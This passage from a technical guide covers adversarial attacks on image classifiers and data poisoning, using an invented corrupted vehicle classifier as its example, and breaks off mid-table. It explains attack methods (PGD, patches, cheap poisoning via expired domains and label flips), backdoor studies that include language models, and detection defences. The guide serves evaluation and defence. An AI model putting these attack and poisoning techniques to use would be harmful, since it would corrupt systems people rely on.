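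3. Move every value by a small fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull any value that has passed the limit back to it. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, perhaps 20 times, and then try again from other starting points.

Steps 2 to 4 amount to one formula, in which Π is the projection:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = Π( *x*ₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ *L*(θ, *x*ₜ, *y*)) ).

Robust accuracy is the share of test images the model still labels correctly after the strongest alteration tried. Images it got wrong before any alteration also count as failures. One undefended handwritten-digit classifier tested by Mądry and colleagues fell from 99.2% accuracy to 6.4% when the images were altered in a single large step.

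### Reporting results by source and target class

Robust accuracy counts an ambulance read as a civilian truck and one read as a military truck as the same error. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) define an untargeted attack as one that succeeds with any wrong label, *f*(*x*′) ≠ *y*, and a targeted attack as one that needs a particular label, *f*(*x*′) = *t*. They note that papers proposing defences usually report untargeted results, because a model that resists all untargeted attacks also resists targeted ones. But when a model fails on 40% of altered images, the evaluator needs to know which wrong labels an attack can produce for those images.

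Suppose two versions of the invented vehicle classifier each have a robust accuracy of 60% on the 1,000 test ambulances. The table shows how many of these ambulances an attacker could make each version assign to each wrong class. Some ambulances are counted under more than one class.

| Class the attacker wants | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Armoured vehicle | 12 | 150 |
| Military truck | 20 | 370 |
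| Civilian truck | 385 | 60 |
| Any wrong class | 400 | 400 |

Only the first two rows reverse the category. The penalties set earlier were 100 for an ambulance read as either military class and 2 for one read as a civilian truck. Under those penalties, an attacker who always picks the most harmful label available could do at most 3,936 units of damage to version A, but at least 37,060 to version B.

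An untargeted search can't fill in this table, because it may record "civilian truck" for an ambulance that the classifier could also have been made to label "military truck". The evaluator has to run a separate targeted search for each ordered pair of classes, which means twelve searches for a classifier with four classes. If time is short, the pairs with the highest penalties should come first.

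### Why a weak search flatters the model

Mądry and colleagues also used adversarial training, in which a network is trained on altered images and the alterations are recomputed as its weights change. Their CIFAR-10 network labelled 87.3% of clean images correctly. Its accuracy was 56.1% on images altered by a one-step search, 50.0% with seven steps and 45.8% with 20, under the same limit on the alterations each time. A stronger search might have found more failures, so robust accuracy measured this way is an upper bound on the true figure.

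Adding steps to a search doesn't help if the gradient has rounded to zero, because the search then has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, explain that this can happen when a network's scores for the classes are so far apart that the probability of the correct class rounds to 1. Multiplying all the scores by a large constant can cause this without changing any of the model's labels. One network got 79.67% of images right under a search using the usual loss, but only 41.16% under a search using a loss that is unaffected by the scale of the scores.

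Croce and Hein combined four searches into a package called AutoAttack, which uses the same settings for every model. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that set their step sizes automatically, one using the usual loss and the other the scale-free loss. The third looks for the smallest alteration that changes the predicted label. The fourth makes random changes and keeps those that help, so it needs no gradient. An image counts as a failure if any of the four succeeds.

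Under AutoAttack, 48 of 49 models from recent papers had lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight of those. One network, for which its designers had reported 31.4%, scored 89.48% against AutoAttack's first search alone and 0% against the full package.

A standard package such as AutoAttack makes results comparable, but Croce and Hein recommend it only as a minimum test. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes networks on which AutoAttack's gradient searches can fail. Its gradient-free search can still work on them, but it also fails if the model switches at random among several such networks.

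### Testing by someone who knows the defence

A tester who knows how a defence works can design a search for altered inputs that defeat it, which researchers call an adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues did this for thirteen defences published at leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of all of them. Almost all the original papers had included an adaptive attack, but such papers often reuse one built for an earlier defence. The attacks that worked were simpler than those in the papers and usually targeted either the whole system at once or the one or two components that mattered.

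One of these defences keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change in the image can then make the output jump, so the gradient is useless for guiding a search. The defence's designers reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%. When Croce and Hein tested it, the search for the smallest alteration caused no misclassifications, but the random search reduced accuracy to 20.4%, and all four searches together reduced it to 18.5%. A tester who had read how the defence worked would have known to start with a search that doesn't use gradients.

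*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. Researchers disagree somewhat about how much adaptive testing is necessary. RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for robust models, argues that standard attacks are mostly accurate enough if it restricts the kinds of models allowed, though it also accepts adaptive results. Tramèr and colleagues maintain that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, since each defence needs its own.

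That second claim looks weaker than it did in 2020. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini and colleagues gave AI agents the description and code of published image defences and asked them to write attacks. The best agent in the first version of the paper broke 21% of the real-world defences. In the later version, a combination of agents broke 37% of them, and 87% of a set rewritten as teaching exercises. Those agents used 2025 models such as Claude Opus 4, and current ones would probably do better. An agent's failure to break a defence is still weak evidence that the defence works.

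A supplier of a vehicle classifier may add a filter that cleans up images or rejects suspicious ones. The evaluator should ask for the code and a description of every step between the camera and the label, then attack the whole chain. If the supplier refuses because the defence depends on secrecy, the evaluator has reason to doubt the defence.

### Scores in 2026

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench with ordinary ones. The table gives the most robust model on each benchmark as of July 2026, measured with AutoAttack.

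| Benchmark and limit | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Clean accuracy of the best ordinary model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per colour value | 93.6 | 75.3 | 99.5 |
| CIFAR-10, overall change of 0.5 | 95.5 | 87.3 | 99.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per colour value | 75.1 | 44.8 | 96.1 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per colour value | 78.8 | 62.1 | 91.0 |

Models have made real progress since Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network, which scores 44.0% on the first of these tests, but the best model still gets a quarter of the small photographs wrong after changes that a person would hardly notice. Progress on the leaderboard has also stalled, since its newest models date from 2024. The top model on all four benchmarks uses *MeanSparse* (2024), a method that suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal features. *MeanSparse* reports that most of the benefit remained under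 an adaptive attack, but that test used a ResNet-18, which is much smaller than the networks at the top of the leaderboard.

Making a model robust also lowers its accuracy on clean inputs. Bunzel finds that robust models score 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points lower on average, depending on the benchmark, than ordinary models of the same or a similar design. If the vehicle classifier lost even 3.5 points, its accuracy would be 93.5%, and an honest supplier's model would fail the 95% threshold that the corrupted model passed.

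A high robust accuracy doesn't show that a model has learned the intended category, either. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each labeled differently by two of four robust ImageNet classifiers. One might answer "garbage truck" and the other "military plane". Sixty people then chose between the same two labels. Each classifier matched individual people's choices on 48.6% to 51.3% of the pictures for which it was one of the two classifiers, while the majority choice of the other participants matched them on 85.0% to 86.8%.

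The classifiers' average of about 50% is weak evidence against them, because only one of the two classifiers can match a person's answer on each picture. One classifier could still have usually matched people's answers, but none did. A fairer test used 17 other robust models that had no part in making the pictures. They matched people's answers 67.3% of the time, while two people judging the same picture agreed 81.3% of the time.

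### From pixels to objects

An orange stripe changes colour values by far more than 8 steps, so none of the searches above would find the fault in the invented classifier. Similarly, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that adversarial training against one kind of alteration does not protect against others. The test's limit on alterations should therefore come from the written description of the adversary. For example, someone who can paint roofs can change part of the image by any amount but can't change the rest.

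Such a person also can't control the camera's angle or distance, or the light. A pattern computed for one photograph may stop working when the vehicle turns. The search has to find a pattern that works on average across many conditions, so it maximises

(1/*n*) Σ log *P*( *t* | *r*ᵢ(*x*′) ),

where *t* is the label the attacker wants, *x*′ is the image with the pattern added, and each *r*ᵢ is a random change of angle, distance or lighting. This method, expectation over transformation, comes from Anish Athalye and colleagues. They used it in 2017 to make a 3D-printed turtle that a standard classifier labelled a rifle from most viewpoints. People could still see that it was a turtle, though its shell had an odd pattern.

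For a flat patch, the evaluator can simulate these conditions by rotating, resizing and brightening the image. For a solid object, the evaluator needs a 3D model and software that draws it from different directions. In either case, the evaluator should also print or build the result and photograph it, because printers don't reproduce colours exactly and simulations leave out some real-world effects.

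A change of viewpoint can also fool a model without any added pattern. Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Based Adversarial Attack*, start with a few photographs of one thing, such as a particular corgi, and train an image generator to draw it in new poses and places. They then sample images that are likely under the generator and that the classifier gives the attacker's label:

*p*(image) ∝ *p*(image | the corgi) × *p*(image | the attacker's label),

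where the second factor is large for images to which the classifier gives that label. They report higher success rates than for attacks that start from a single image, because there are many more pictures to choose from. An evaluator could do the same with photographs of one ambulance and look for views that the model reads as a military truck. The danger is that the generator may draw something that really does look like a military truck. People who don't know the model's answers should check that each picture still shows the ambulance.

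### Finding false associations with generated features

Patches that fool a classifier often look like noise, which makes it hard to learn anything from them. *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (Casper, Nadeau and colleagues, 2021) introduces a way to make patches that people can describe. The method adjusts the internal values of an image generator instead of the pixels. It inserts the generated patches into many different photographs and searches for the patch that most reliably makes the classifier assign the chosen label. Because the generator has learned to produce realistic images, the patches tend to contain recognisable shapes and objects.

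These patches also worked in print. Casper and colleagues made 100, chose the ten that did best in digital tests, and photographed each next to nine everyday objects. The classifier had identified all nine objects correctly without a patch. When a patch was present, the classifier's average confidence in the attacker's label was 31%, though this varied widely between photographs. A typical patch would probably do worse than these ten. In the digital tests, using an ordinary picture of the target class as a patch gave an average confidence of 0.24%.

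The patches can also suggest what the classifier has wrongly learned. When Casper and colleagues searched for patches that made the network classify bees as flies, the results contained brightly coloured balls, which suggested that the network associated a bee plus coloured balls with a fly. To test this, they pasted a photograph of a traffic light into a picture of a bee. The network had classified the original picture as a bee with 55% confidence, and it classified the altered one as a fly with 97% confidence. They call this a copy-and-paste attack. It is good evidence for the explanation because the traffic light is a natural image that no search has adjusted, so a hidden pattern in it can't have caused the change.

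It is less clear how often copy-and-paste attacks succeed. The published examples show the six photographs out of 50 in which the pasted object most increased the network's confidence in the wrong label. For most of the attacks, the team had also tried up to ten different objects. The examples therefore show that the false associations exist but don't give a success rate. To measure one, an evaluator should choose the object using one set of images and then count how often it changes the label on a new set.

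For the vehicle classifier, the evaluator would search for patches that make it label ambulances as military trucks. If several patches contained orange diagonals, the evaluator would then paste a plain orange stripe onto ordinary ambulances and run the paired test described earlier. The search may miss the stripe because it could find another weakness first. Someone also has to notice what the patches have in common.

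### Certified robustness

A search can miss an alteration that changes the label, but randomised smoothing can prove that no alteration below a certain size will do so. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, has the model classify each copy, and returns the most common answer. Each colour value gets its own noise, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If two images differ only slightly, their noisy copies overlap so much that the share of copies given each label can't differ by much.

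Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter worked out the exact guarantee in 2019. If the most common class has probability *p*A under the noise and the runner-up has probability *p*B, the answer stays the same for every alteration with an overall size below

*R* = (σ/2) × ( Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B) ),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The overall size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With σ = 0.5, *p*A = 0.9 and *p*B = 0.1, the two terms are 1.28 and −1.28, so *R* = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

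Colour values here run from 0 to 1. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 of them, and a change of 0.64 spread evenly across the image shifts each value by less than half a step on a 255-step scale. If the attacker changes only 1% of the values, each of those can shift by about 4 steps. Fresh orange paint on a white roof would shift some values by well over 100 steps.

The evaluator also has to estimate the two probabilities by sampling. If the model classifies all 1,000 noisy copies as an ambulance, the formula used earlier for error-free tests gives 95% confidence that *p*A is at least 0.997. The certified radius is then about 1.37. A larger radius requires more copies or more noise, but most networks need special training to classify very noisy images.

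Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model labels correctly with a radius of at least *r*. Apart from a small sampling error, it is a lower bound on the model's true robust accuracy at that limit, while a search gives an upper bound, and the two bounds can be far apart. Croce and Hein noted in 2020 that provable methods were not yet competitive with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 for large alterations. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* concludes that no defence yet combines proof, scale and practical robustness for the image-and-text systems it considers.

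The guarantee applies only to the smoothed system, so it no longer holds if the user runs the network once per image to save time. It doesn't cover rotation or a new viewpoint, both of which change many pixels. It guarantees only that the label won't change, not that the label is right. If the corrupted vehicle classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies of a striped ambulance as military trucks and 10% as ambulances, the wrong label, "military truck", is certified with a radius of 0.64.

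## Searching the training data for poisoned examples

An evaluator who has the training data can look for the examples that caused the model's fault. Suppose the supplier of the vehicle classifier hands over 100,000 training images. In 100 of them, the bribed contractor has labelled an ambulance that has an orange stripe as a military truck. The evaluator has to find those 100 images, 0.1% of the data, without knowing about the stripe.

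### How poison gets in

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. Whoever owns an address can change the picture after the dataset's maintainers have listed it. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, found that many of the domains on such lists had expired and were for sale. In 2023, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million pictures. For $1,000, a buyer could have controlled at least 0.05% of that list, or at least 0.6% of FaceScrub, an older and much smaller collection of faces.

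Someone who buys a domain can change the images but not the captions. To test whether changing the images was enough, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the total) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The attack made the model mislabel a chosen image 60% of the time. They also looked for signs that someone had already poisoned a public dataset this way, and found none.

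One recommended defense is for dataset maintainers to publish a hash of every picture. But a hash also changes when a website harmlessly resizes a picture. By April 2022, about 175 million of the pictures in LAION-400M differed from the originals, so discarding every picture whose hash had changed would have removed more than 40% of the dataset.

A supplier may pay crowd workers to label images or use another model to do it, and a dishonest labeller can also poison the data without altering the images. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, reproduced an attack that changes only labels. Flipping 3% of the labels in CIFAR-10 made a network classify 99.7% of trucks with the trigger as deer, while clean accuracy fell by about three percentage points.

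A supplier can also inherit poison from a dataset that someone else built. Smaller datasets often take their images from larger ones, and a saved copy of a website preserves whatever was there when it was made. Wikipedia's editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker can predict when the official snapshot will reach a given article and edit that article just beforehand. The evaluator should therefore ask where each image came from, who labelled it and when the supplier downloaded it. If most of the suspicious images share a source or a labeller, that is evidence of poisoning.

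### How few examples are enough

In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026), Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues tested ten backdoor attacks on four standard image datasets. The table shows the results of poisoning 0.3% of the training images (150 images in CIFAR-10) with a simple patch.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, honest model (%) | Clean accuracy, poisoned model (%) | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
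| CIFAR-10 | 94.7 | 94.7 | 100 |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.3 | 73.5 | 99.8 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 59.2 | 59.1 | 94.0 |
| Imagenette | 87.7 | 88.1 | 86.7 |

Some of the stealthier attacks were much less reliable. One attack, designed to make poisoned images hard to separate from clean ones, succeeded 92.2% of the time on CIFAR-10 but less than 3% on the other three datasets.

Seddik and Seddik's *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation of why so little poison is needed. In a model whose internal features are fixed before training, the trigger strength needed for a given success rate scales as π^(−1/2), where π is the share of a class that the attacker poisons. An attacker who poisons a hundredth as many images therefore needs a trigger ten times as strong. Modern networks learn their features during training and can develop one that detects the trigger. The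 required strength then scales as π^(−1/4), so the same attacker needs a trigger only about three times as strong. The derivation is for a single artificial neuron, but in their experiments on three image datasets, including CIFAR-10, weaker triggers also sufficed against networks that learn features.

In principle, one poisoned example can be enough to plant a backdoor. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) prove this for simple linear models and a common type of neural network in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*. Their proof may require an example far larger than any ordinary input, though a much smaller one could be enough in their experiments. They did not study whether a search of the data would find it.

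Adding clean images may not dilute the poison. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) found that, in models trained on captioned pictures, attack success levelled off at about 35 poisoned samples per target image. The pattern is clearer in language models. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of very different sizes, even though the larger ones had trained on far more clean text.

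### Activation clustering

A poisoned network gives a striped ambulance and a real military truck the same label for different reasons, and its internal activity may reveal the difference. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, proposed a search based on this idea:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. Run every training image through it and record the activity of the last hidden layer, just before the output.
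3. Sort the records by class and compress each one to about ten numbers.
4. Split each class into the two groups that fit the records best.
5. Decide whether either group is poison.

The fourth step always produces two groups, even in a clean class, so the result depends on the fifth step. The best of the three tests that Chen and colleagues tried was to retrain the network without one group and see how it labels the images left out. The network mostly gives a clean group its old label, but it tends to give poisoned images the label of their true class.

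A quicker test compares the sizes of the two groups. Clean classes split no more unevenly than 70 to 30, so a group much smaller than 30% is suspicious. The third test uses the silhouette score, which measures how well separated the groups are. Clean classes scored 0.11 or less and most poisoned ones 0.13 or more, but two poisoned classes scored only 0.10 and 0.09. *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) found this score very sensitive to the dataset and the network, so an evaluator shouldn't reuse a threshold from another project.

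When 10% of the handwritten digits in each class were poisoned, the clustering separated them from the clean ones with 99.97% accuracy, while clustering the raw pixels was only 58.6% accurate. But if the vehicle training set has the same mix of classes as the test set, about 30,000 of its images are labelled military truck, and only 0.3% of those are striped ambulances, far less than 10%. Splitting the images into two groups might well separate them by a bigger natural difference, such as the colour of the trucks.

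### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, give each image a score instead of assigning it to a group. They also train a network on the suspect data and take its internal representation *R*(*x*) of each image, which is a list of numbers. For each class, they compute the average representation *R̄* and the direction *v* in which the representations vary most. The score of image *i* is its squared projection on that direction:

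τᵢ = ( (*R*(*x*ᵢ) − *R̄*) · *v* )².

If the poisoned images lie well to one side of the rest of the class, they stretch the class in that direction and get high scores. The evaluator removes the highest-scoring images from every class and retrains from scratch. The number to remove from each class is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned images the evaluator thinks a class could contain.

Tran and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class, by adding 250 or 500 marked and mislabelled images to one class. Before the search, the networks in their main experiment misclassified between 74% and 99.9% of marked test images. After the search and retraining, the rate was within about one percentage point of a clean network's. Even in one case where the search missed 57 of the 250 poisoned images, the retrained network misclassified only 2.0% of marked test images.

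They also prove that the method can separate the two groups if

(distance between the clean and poisoned averages)² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

where ε is the poisoned share of the class and σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. With 5% poison, the averages must be about 11σ apart. With the 0.33% in the vehicle example, they must be about 42σ apart. The search may still work at smaller distances, but there is no guarantee. The evaluator also has to guess ε. A guess of 1% would remove 1,500 images from the vehicle data even if none of them were poisoned.

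### Comparing labels with independent features

Both of these searches look inside a network that has already learned the false labels. Dey and Islam measured how much this matters when checking labels. In one test, they scored each image by the share of its 20 most similar images that have a different label:

*d*(*i*) = (number of the 20 nearest neighbours whose label differs from that of *i*) / 20.

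Which images count as neighbours depends on the representation, so they ran the same check on several. They tested an attack that makes a network classify dogs with a trigger as cats. When they first used the poisoned network's own representation, a random poisoned image looked more suspicious than a random clean one 54.6% of the time, little better than guessing. With DINOv2, a public image model that had never seen the labels, the figure was 96.7%. It was 99.5% with a network of the original design trained on correct labels, so the false labels had spoiled the first check.

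A second check flags an image if it resembles the average of another class more than that of its own. The table compares this check, using DINOv2, with three searches that use the poisoned network. Each figure is the number of clean images lost in catching 90% of the 1,500 poisoned ones. SPECTRE is a later refinement of spectral signatures.

| Search | Trucks read as deer | Dogs read as cats |
|---|---|---|
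| Spectral signatures | 11,145 | Never reached 90% |
| Activation clustering | 8,630 | 23,617 |
| SPECTRE | 8,555 | Never reached 90% |
| Comparison with class averages | 69 | 2,082 |

Dey and Islam then retrained the network on the examples that the class-average check had kept. The attack success rate fell from 99.7% to 0.2% for trucks, but only from 94.7% to 24.3% for dogs. Even a network trained on correct labels classifies about 6% of the triggered dogs as cats, because the two classes look alike. Ambulances and military trucks seen from above are probably closer to the dog and cat case.

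Another kind of label audit uses cross-validation to find labels that differ from a trained classifier's predictions. A standard version, Confident Learning, ranked the dog images slightly better overall than the class-average check did. But when both methods removed the same number of images, the attack success rate after retraining was 67.3% with Confident Learning and 25.7% with the class-average check. An evaluator should therefore judge an audit by testing the retrained model.

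The vehicle example shows a weakness in the neighbour check. If the independent model groups images by their markings, the nearest neighbours of a striped ambulance will be other striped ambulances. The contractor has labelled them all as military trucks, so their labels match and the check misses them. The class-average check should do better because 100 missing images would hardly change the average of the 10,000 or so remaining ambulances. But an attacker who knows about that check can choose labels to get past it. When Dey and Islam simulated this, the check found only 1.4% of the flipped labels.

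Their tests also used only CIFAR-10, whose images resemble the web pictures that DINOv2 was trained on, and did not cover satellite images or other unfamiliar material. Before relying on this kind of audit for overhead photographs, an evaluator should check that trusted photographs of the same class are neighbours.

### Looking for shifts in concepts

*What's Pulling the Strings?* (Chang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents ConceptLens, which compares each picture with words that describe it. ConceptLens uses a model already trained on millions of captioned pictures to take three measurements: how similar the picture is to the whole description, how confidently the model fills in a missing word after seeing the picture, and which part of the picture the model associates with each word. It learns the normal range of these measurements from ordinary examples and flags anything far outside that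 range.

In a test with 500 pictures of dogs, ConceptLens found all the examples from two poisoning attacks and wrongly flagged 0.4% of the clean ones. A simpler method, which compares pictures with their captions, found 77% of the examples from one attack and 89% from the other, but wrongly flagged 19% of the clean ones. The test involved a model that generates pictures from text, so it is only indirect evidence about classifiers.

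For the vehicle data, the evaluator could compare each image with a phrase such as "a military truck seen from above". A large red cross on the roof might stand out, if the model can recognise one at that scale. Chang and colleagues also report a kind of poison that ConceptLens misses. They trained a model to produce images of Pepsi whenever a prompt mentioned cola, using pictures that did show cola. The pictures and captions agreed, so there was too little shift to detect.

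### Poison with correct labels

A careful person will notice that a striped ambulance labelled "military truck" is mislabelled, but in clean-label poisoning the poisoned images have labels that look correct. For example, an attacker changes the pixels of a frog picture so slightly that people still see a frog, but the network's internal representation of it resembles that of a particular airplane. Training on this picture with the label "frog" can then lead the network to label that airplane as a frog too.

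Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, showed that adding one correctly labelled image to the training set can make a network that tells dogs from fish misclassify a chosen test picture. The attack worked in all 1,099 trials, and overall accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average. The conditions favoured the attack, since they retrained only the last layer, which had more weights than there were training images. When they trained the whole network on a different task, they needed about 50 poisoned images and succeeded at most 60% of the time.

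Inspection by eye is a poor defence against poison that alters images but leaves their labels correct. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of such poison. A neighbour check can still help, because the altered frog lies among airplanes in the network's representation and its correct label differs from theirs.

### What a list of suspects contains

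Suppose a search finds 95% of poisoned images and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. With 100 poisoned images among 100,000, it returns

0.95 × 100 + 0.01 × 99,900 = 95 + 999 = 1,094 images.

Only 9% of the images that the search flags are poisoned. For half of them to be poisoned, the search would have to wrongly flag fewer than one clean image in a thousand. Even with the rates that ConceptLens achieved on dogs, the search would flag about 500 images, of which 20% would be poisoned.

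The length of the list is weak evidence of whether the data is poisoned. The same search would flag about 1,000 images in a clean dataset, and a false-alarm rate of 1.1% instead of 1% would account for all the extra images on this list.

Still, at ten seconds per image, one person could check the list in about three hours, while the full dataset would take 278. A random sample of 50 images from the list would include at least one poisoned image about 99% of the time, compared with 5% for a sample of the same size from the whole dataset. As with the test set, the reviewers should label each image before they see its existing label. If they find dozens of ambulances labelled as military trucks, all with an orange stripe, they have also found the trigger. They can then search the other images for orange stripes, which should turn up the five that the first search missed.

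When poisoned examples have correct labels, reviewers need closer forensic examination to confirm even a few. Han and colleagues designed SAGE to find the rest from a handful of confirmed ones. It compares every other image with a small set that experts have verified as clean or poisoned, giving the most weight to the most similar verified images. In CIFAR-10, with 500 poisoned images and no trigger, SAGE found at least 480 and discarded less than 2% of the data, so about half or more of the discarded images were poisoned. Many other methods need an entirely clean reference set. One of them did worse than guessing when just one of its 100 reference images was poisoned.

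No single search is enough. Tajalli and colleagues found that attacks that left little trace in the images often left a clear one inside the model, and vice versa. The searches also work best with different representations. In the dog attack, activation clustering did well on the poisoned network's representation but worse than guessing on DINOv2's, because DINOv2 had never learned the trigger. Running several searches produces more false alarms, however. Two independent searches that each wrongly flag 1% of clean images would together flag almost 2,000 clean images in the vehicle data.

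### Retraining without the flagged images

The evaluator then retrains the model from scratch without the flagged images and compares it with the original on new pictures. If the original classifies striped ambulances as military trucks and the retrained model doesn't, the removed images probably caused the fault. To check whether having less data could explain the change, the evaluator can train a third model with the same number of images removed at random.

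Chen and colleagues found a faster way to repair a handwritten-digit classifier than retraining it from scratch. They gave the poisoned images their correct labels and continued training on those images for 14 passes, whereas retraining took 80 passes through the full dataset. Their method requires knowing the correct labels, and it can't repair the damage from poisoned images that were already labeled correctly.

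Deleting everything on the list could harm the model. Searches for outliers tend to pick unusual pictures, so the 999 clean images may include most of the ambulances photographed in snow. A model trained without those could fail on ambulances in snow. The evaluator should put back any image that a reviewer has cleared, unless correctly labelled poison is a serious possibility.

The fault may also not come from the data the supplier handed over. The evaluator can test this by training a new model on all of that data. If the supplied model misreads striped ambulances and the new model consistently does not, the supplier may have handed over a cleaned copy of the data, or someone may have changed the weights after training.

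## Searching a finished model for hidden triggers

A buyer who has a model's weights but not its training data can still compute how any change to an image would affect the model's output. Trigger reconstruction uses this to find a pattern that makes the model assign a given label. The buyer needs a set of clean images but doesn't need to know what the trigger looks like.

### The smallest pattern that forces a label

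Someone would have to alter a large part of most images to make a clean classifier label every vehicle a military truck. If the model has a backdoor for that label, adding a small trigger can be enough. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) uses this difference to test for backdoors, searching for the smallest change that makes the model assign each label.

The search describes a possible trigger with a pattern Δ, which gives a colour for every pixel, and a mask *m*, which gives every pixel a number from 0 to 1. Where the mask is 0 the original image shows, and where it is 1 the pattern replaces it. The image with the trigger added is therefore

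*x*′ = (1 − *m*) · *x* + *m* · Δ.

For each label *t*, the search finds the mask and pattern that give

min Σ *L*(θ, *x*′, *t*) + λ|*m*|,

where the sum runs over the clean images, *L* is the loss when *t* counts as the right answer, and |*m*| is the sum of all the mask's values. The first term falls as more images get the label *t*, and the second falls as the mask shrinks. The program adjusts λ as it goes so that the pattern works on more than 99% of the images. As in an evasion search, the weights stay fixed, but here one pattern has to work on every image.

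The search finds some mask for every label, even in a clean model, so the evaluator has to compare their sizes. Suppose the masks for a ten-class model have sizes 95, 97, 98, 99, 100, 102, 103, 105, 110 and 20. The calculation is:

1. The median size is 99.5.
2. The last class is 79.5 away from the median, and the others are between 0.5 and 10.5 away. The median of these ten distances is 3.0.
3. Multiplying by 1.4826 makes this comparable to a standard deviation and gives about 4.45.
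4. The last class scores 79.5 / 4.45, or about 18. The threshold is 2.

The evaluator ignores the class with a mask of 110, which scores 2.4, because only small masks are suspicious. Using the mean and the ordinary standard deviation would give the last class a score of only 2.8, because its own small mask greatly increases the standard deviation.

The comparison is less reliable with few classes. If the masks for the four-class vehicle model had sizes 88, 96, 99 and 101, the smallest would score 2.6 and look suspicious, although it is only about a tenth smaller than the others. Comparing each mask with the masks for the same class in a reference pool of vehicle classifiers would be safer.

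### Real triggers and natural ones

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models that recognised digits, traffic signs or faces. All six scored above 3, while clean versions scored below 2. In four of the models, the reconstructed pattern was in the same place as the real trigger and looked roughly like it. The other two had been backdoored by an attack that tuned particular neurons. Their reconstructed patterns appeared somewhere else and were at least six times smaller than the real triggers, but still forced the label. An evaluator should therefore judge a reconstructed pattern by trying it on new images, even if it doesn't look like anything an attacker would use.

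The method also flagged some labels that had no backdoor, including 23 in a model that recognised 1,283 people. Wang and colleagues argue that these warnings are still useful, because it is easier to make the model output those labels. But a small trigger isn't always a sign of a fault. In the vehicle example, adding a red cross to the roof of any truck should make a classifier with no backdoor more likely to label it "ambulance", and that alone could make the mask for "ambulance" abnormally small.

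Ex-Ray, one of the methods that Reese and colleagues describe, tries to separate such natural triggers from planted ones. It first finds the smallest set of neurons that distinguishes two classes, meaning that swapping their values between images of the two classes also swaps the labels. It then finds the neurons that distinguish images with the reconstructed trigger from the same images without it. If the two sets largely overlap, the trigger probably reflects a natural difference between the classes. The sets should overlap for a red cross but probably wouldn't for an orange stripe. Adding Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25%.

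### Triggers tied to one source class

The basic search would probably miss the orange stripe because it looks for a pattern that makes the classifier label every kind of vehicle as a military truck, and the stripe has that effect only on ambulances.

Wang and colleagues suggest running a separate search for each ordered pair of classes, using only images from the first class. This method found a backdoor of that kind in a digit classifier. The vehicle model would need twelve searches, one of which would look for a pattern that makes the model label ambulances as military trucks. Here too, the masks will differ in size for reasons unrelated to a backdoor. For example, covering a red cross may be enough to make the model label an ambulance as a civilian truck.

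When a model has many labels, searching every pair is much slower than searching once per label. One search per label took 5.2 hours on the face model, which has 1,283 labels. At the same speed, searching its 1.6 million pairs would take about 278 days.

The search can be shortened. Wang and colleagues found that the labels with the smallest masks stand out after about ten steps, so they stopped early and ran the full search only on likely labels and a random sample of others. This cut the time from 5.2 hours to 1.3. K-Arm, from a team led by Purdue University, works on one label at a time and tends to choose labels whose masks are small or shrinking fast. It also picks some labels at random, because the mask for a real trigger can shrink slowly at first. In one model, the backdoored label's mask was larger than many others until the fifth round. K-Arm reduced scanning time by 62% to 99%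 compared with two methods that search every label.

### Kinds of trigger

Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues (2025), in *DeBackdoor*, distinguish five ways of adding a trigger to an image. The vehicle examples here are invented.

| Kind | Example | Difficulty for a search based on small masks |
|---|---|---|
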